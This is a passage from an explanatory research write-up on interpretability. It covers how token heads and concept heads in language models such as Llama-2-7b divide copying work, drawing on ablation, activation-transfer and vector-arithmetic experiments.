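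The concept score is the same kind of measurement as $\Delta_{12}$, the proposed test of whether a task vector at the label still helps with the second answer token. A positive score means the head moves information about the second token while the model is still predicting the first. Other research also finds information about later tokens in earlier hidden states. For example, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) cites Future Lens, which predicts several upcoming tokens from a single hidden state.

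A head could also get a high concept score by copying the next two tokens as a list, without any representation of the word. To check this, Feucht and colleagues measured the effect on the second of two random tokens and found it was weaker. Single heads have small effects. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b scores 0.0011, about a tenth of a percentage point, which is around ten times the score of the second-strongest.

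The two scores are negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b, although each model has a few heads that rank high on both. The two sets of top-ranked heads overlap more in OLMo-2 and Pythia than in the Llama models.

### Removing each kind of head

To find out what the heads are needed for, the researchers used lists of ten words. In the translation task, the model sees ten French words and the English for the first nine, and has to supply the tenth. Other lists call for synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. The researchers removed the top heads of one kind, replacing their outputs with averages over 1,024 ordinary documents. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

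| Task | Example | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | "any insp" → "any insp" | Accuracy collapses | Accuracy holds up |
| Translate from French | "chiens" → "dogs" | Accuracy falls much more slowly | Accuracy falls quickly |
| Give an antonym | "messy" → "neat" | Accuracy falls much more slowly | Accuracy falls quickly |
| Copy English words | "recover" → "recover" | Little change | Little change |

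The gap between translation and copying random tokens was widest with the top 80 concept heads removed, about 8% of the model's 1,024 heads.

These results are good evidence for two mechanisms, because each removal damages a task that the model can still do after the other removal. A general loss of ability would not produce this pattern. The last row suggests that the model can copy an English word using either its tokens or its meaning alone.

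The separation is less clean in the other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also damages the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also damages translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but they suggest its two routes may be partly fused because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. Less training wouldn't explain the overlap in OLMo-2, the model in which Daniels and colleagues tested translation.

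With only its top 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased text it would otherwise have copied word for word. For instance, "in many cases have caught myself" became "have caught myself many times". When Llama-3-8b had to copy a short Python loop, it wrote an equivalent one-line version. Llama-2-7b also shortened the loop to one line, but its version didn't do the same thing. In Pythia, removing 32 heads produced much poorer paraphrases.

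### The meaning without the language

If concept heads carry meanings, their outputs should work in a different language. Feucht and colleagues tested this with two prompts. One asked Llama-2-7b to translate the Spanish word "niño" (child) into Italian, and the other asked it to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. When they inserted the concept heads' outputs from the Spanish prompt into the Japanese one, the model could produce the Chinese word for "child". According to Feucht's slides, this kind of transfer succeeded almost 40% of the time with 80 heads, close to the model's normal accuracy from Japanese to Chinese.

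Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads, which carry the demonstrated task, instead changed the language of the word and kept its meaning. Outputs from a French–English prompt made a German–Russian prompt produce the word in English. So concept heads mostly determine which word the model writes, and function-vector heads determine the language, much as Lasnier and colleagues found for whole sentences. But the roles aren't completely separate. In both Llama models, the strongest concept head is also the strongest function-vector head, and inserting function-vector outputs from a Spanish–Italian prompt did not turn Chinese output into Italian.

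A follow-up uses the heads' weights to isolate the two kinds of information. In an attention head, the value and output matrices determine what the head copies from a position. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the products of these matrices for the top 80 concept heads:

$$L = \sum_{(l,h)} O_{(l,h)}V_{(l,h)}$$

where *l* is the layer and *h* the head. They multiplied each word's hidden state by *L* and tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. The nearest word was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the unmodified states. Token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either kind of head, presumably because a plural differs from its singular in both meaning and spelling. All of this is from Llama-2-7b, the model with one of the cleanest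 separations, so it may not apply to OLMo-2 or Pythia.

### Type of task, not position in the word

Feucht and colleagues used the second token, "inals", only to recognise concept heads. They didn't use a head's effect on the first token, "card", because either kind of head could promote it. Their scoring procedure therefore doesn't show a division between first and later tokens, with token heads producing "card" and concept heads producing "inals".

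The two kinds of head divide the work by type of task. Token heads matter when the model has to reproduce exact tokens, and concept heads matter when it has to reproduce a meaning. Several results conflict with a division by position:

- If token heads were responsible for first tokens in general, removing them should damage translation as badly as it damages the copying of random tokens. In Llama-2-7b, it doesn't.
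- If concept heads affected only later tokens, inserting their outputs could not reliably replace one Chinese word with another, because most unrelated words already differ in their first token.
- The paraphrases begin with the same words as the original and depart from it later, so token heads are needed well after the start of a copy.

The number of tokens does matter to some extent. When the French words were single tokens, removing concept heads did less harm to translation, and the contrast between the two kinds was clearer for words of two or three tokens. Token heads may also be able to copy a meaning when one token contains all of it. But removing concept heads still did some harm to the single-token words, which would be surprising if they only helped to finish words. (The English translations may have had more than one token, though.)

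Pronouns provide a cleaner test, because "he", "she" and "they" are normally single tokens. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies ten models on short texts about two people. One text refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she". The last sentence returns to the technician and leaves a blank for the pronoun, which should be "they". A model that repeats the most recent pronoun writes "she", and one that relies on a stereotype about technicians writes "he".

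Trinley and colleagues looked for directions in the residual stream that carry each of the three influences by transferring part of the model's state from one text to another and checking whether the pronoun changed as predicted. In Gemma-2-9B, transferring the part fitted to recency produced the predicted pronoun 99% of the time on texts designed to isolate recency, but never on texts designed to isolate stereotypes. The parts for the correct pronoun and the stereotype were harder to tell apart. A combination of all three influences accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' choices.

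They then examined attention heads and found two routes that resemble the two kinds of copying. One route retrieves the occupation and its pronoun as a unit, using a fairly small set of heads, while the other is spread over many heads and repeats the latest pronoun as a token. The two routes compete to fill the same blank, so the two mechanisms here don't correspond to first and later tokens.

### Two routes in the toy model and in language models

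The toy model can also predict a later state from either the label or the latest state, but the final model mostly ignores the label after the first prediction. In Llama-2-7b, by contrast, both copying routes are available for the same word, and the model can still copy ordinary English when it loses one of them.

The evidence for separate components is also stronger in Llama-2-7b than in the toy circuits. Feucht's group removed each kind of head and found tasks that needed one kind but not the other, while Daniels and colleagues didn't run this test. The Llama-2-7b result shows that a transformer can develop two copying mechanisms, but it doesn't support the claim that transformers use one mechanism to begin an answer and another to continue it.

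It's unclear whether the two kinds of copying develop in the same order as the toy model's two kinds of recall. Concept heads learn to attend to the ends of words during training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that they still develop under HAPAX, a training method for studying in-context learning beyond the copying of repeated phrases, so they may not depend on strong literal copying. Feucht and colleagues tracked the top four heads of each kind across checkpoints of OLMo-2-7b, so researchers could check whether the concept heads change around step 50,000, when first-token accuracy in translation jumps.

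A numbered list would allow a closer comparison with the toy model. Suppose item 1 is "cardinals", item 2 is "cardigans", and the tokenizer splits them into "card" plus "inals" or "igans". The model has to copy item 1 and already has "1. card". The token "card" fits both words, just as the shared next state in the toy task fits every system, so only the number shows which ending is right. If Llama-2-7b normally wrote "inals" but confused the endings without its concept heads, those heads would be carrying information retrieved with the label over to the second token, which the toy model fails to do. Removing token heads as well would be a useful control, because a head that matches all of "1. card" could also find the right ending.
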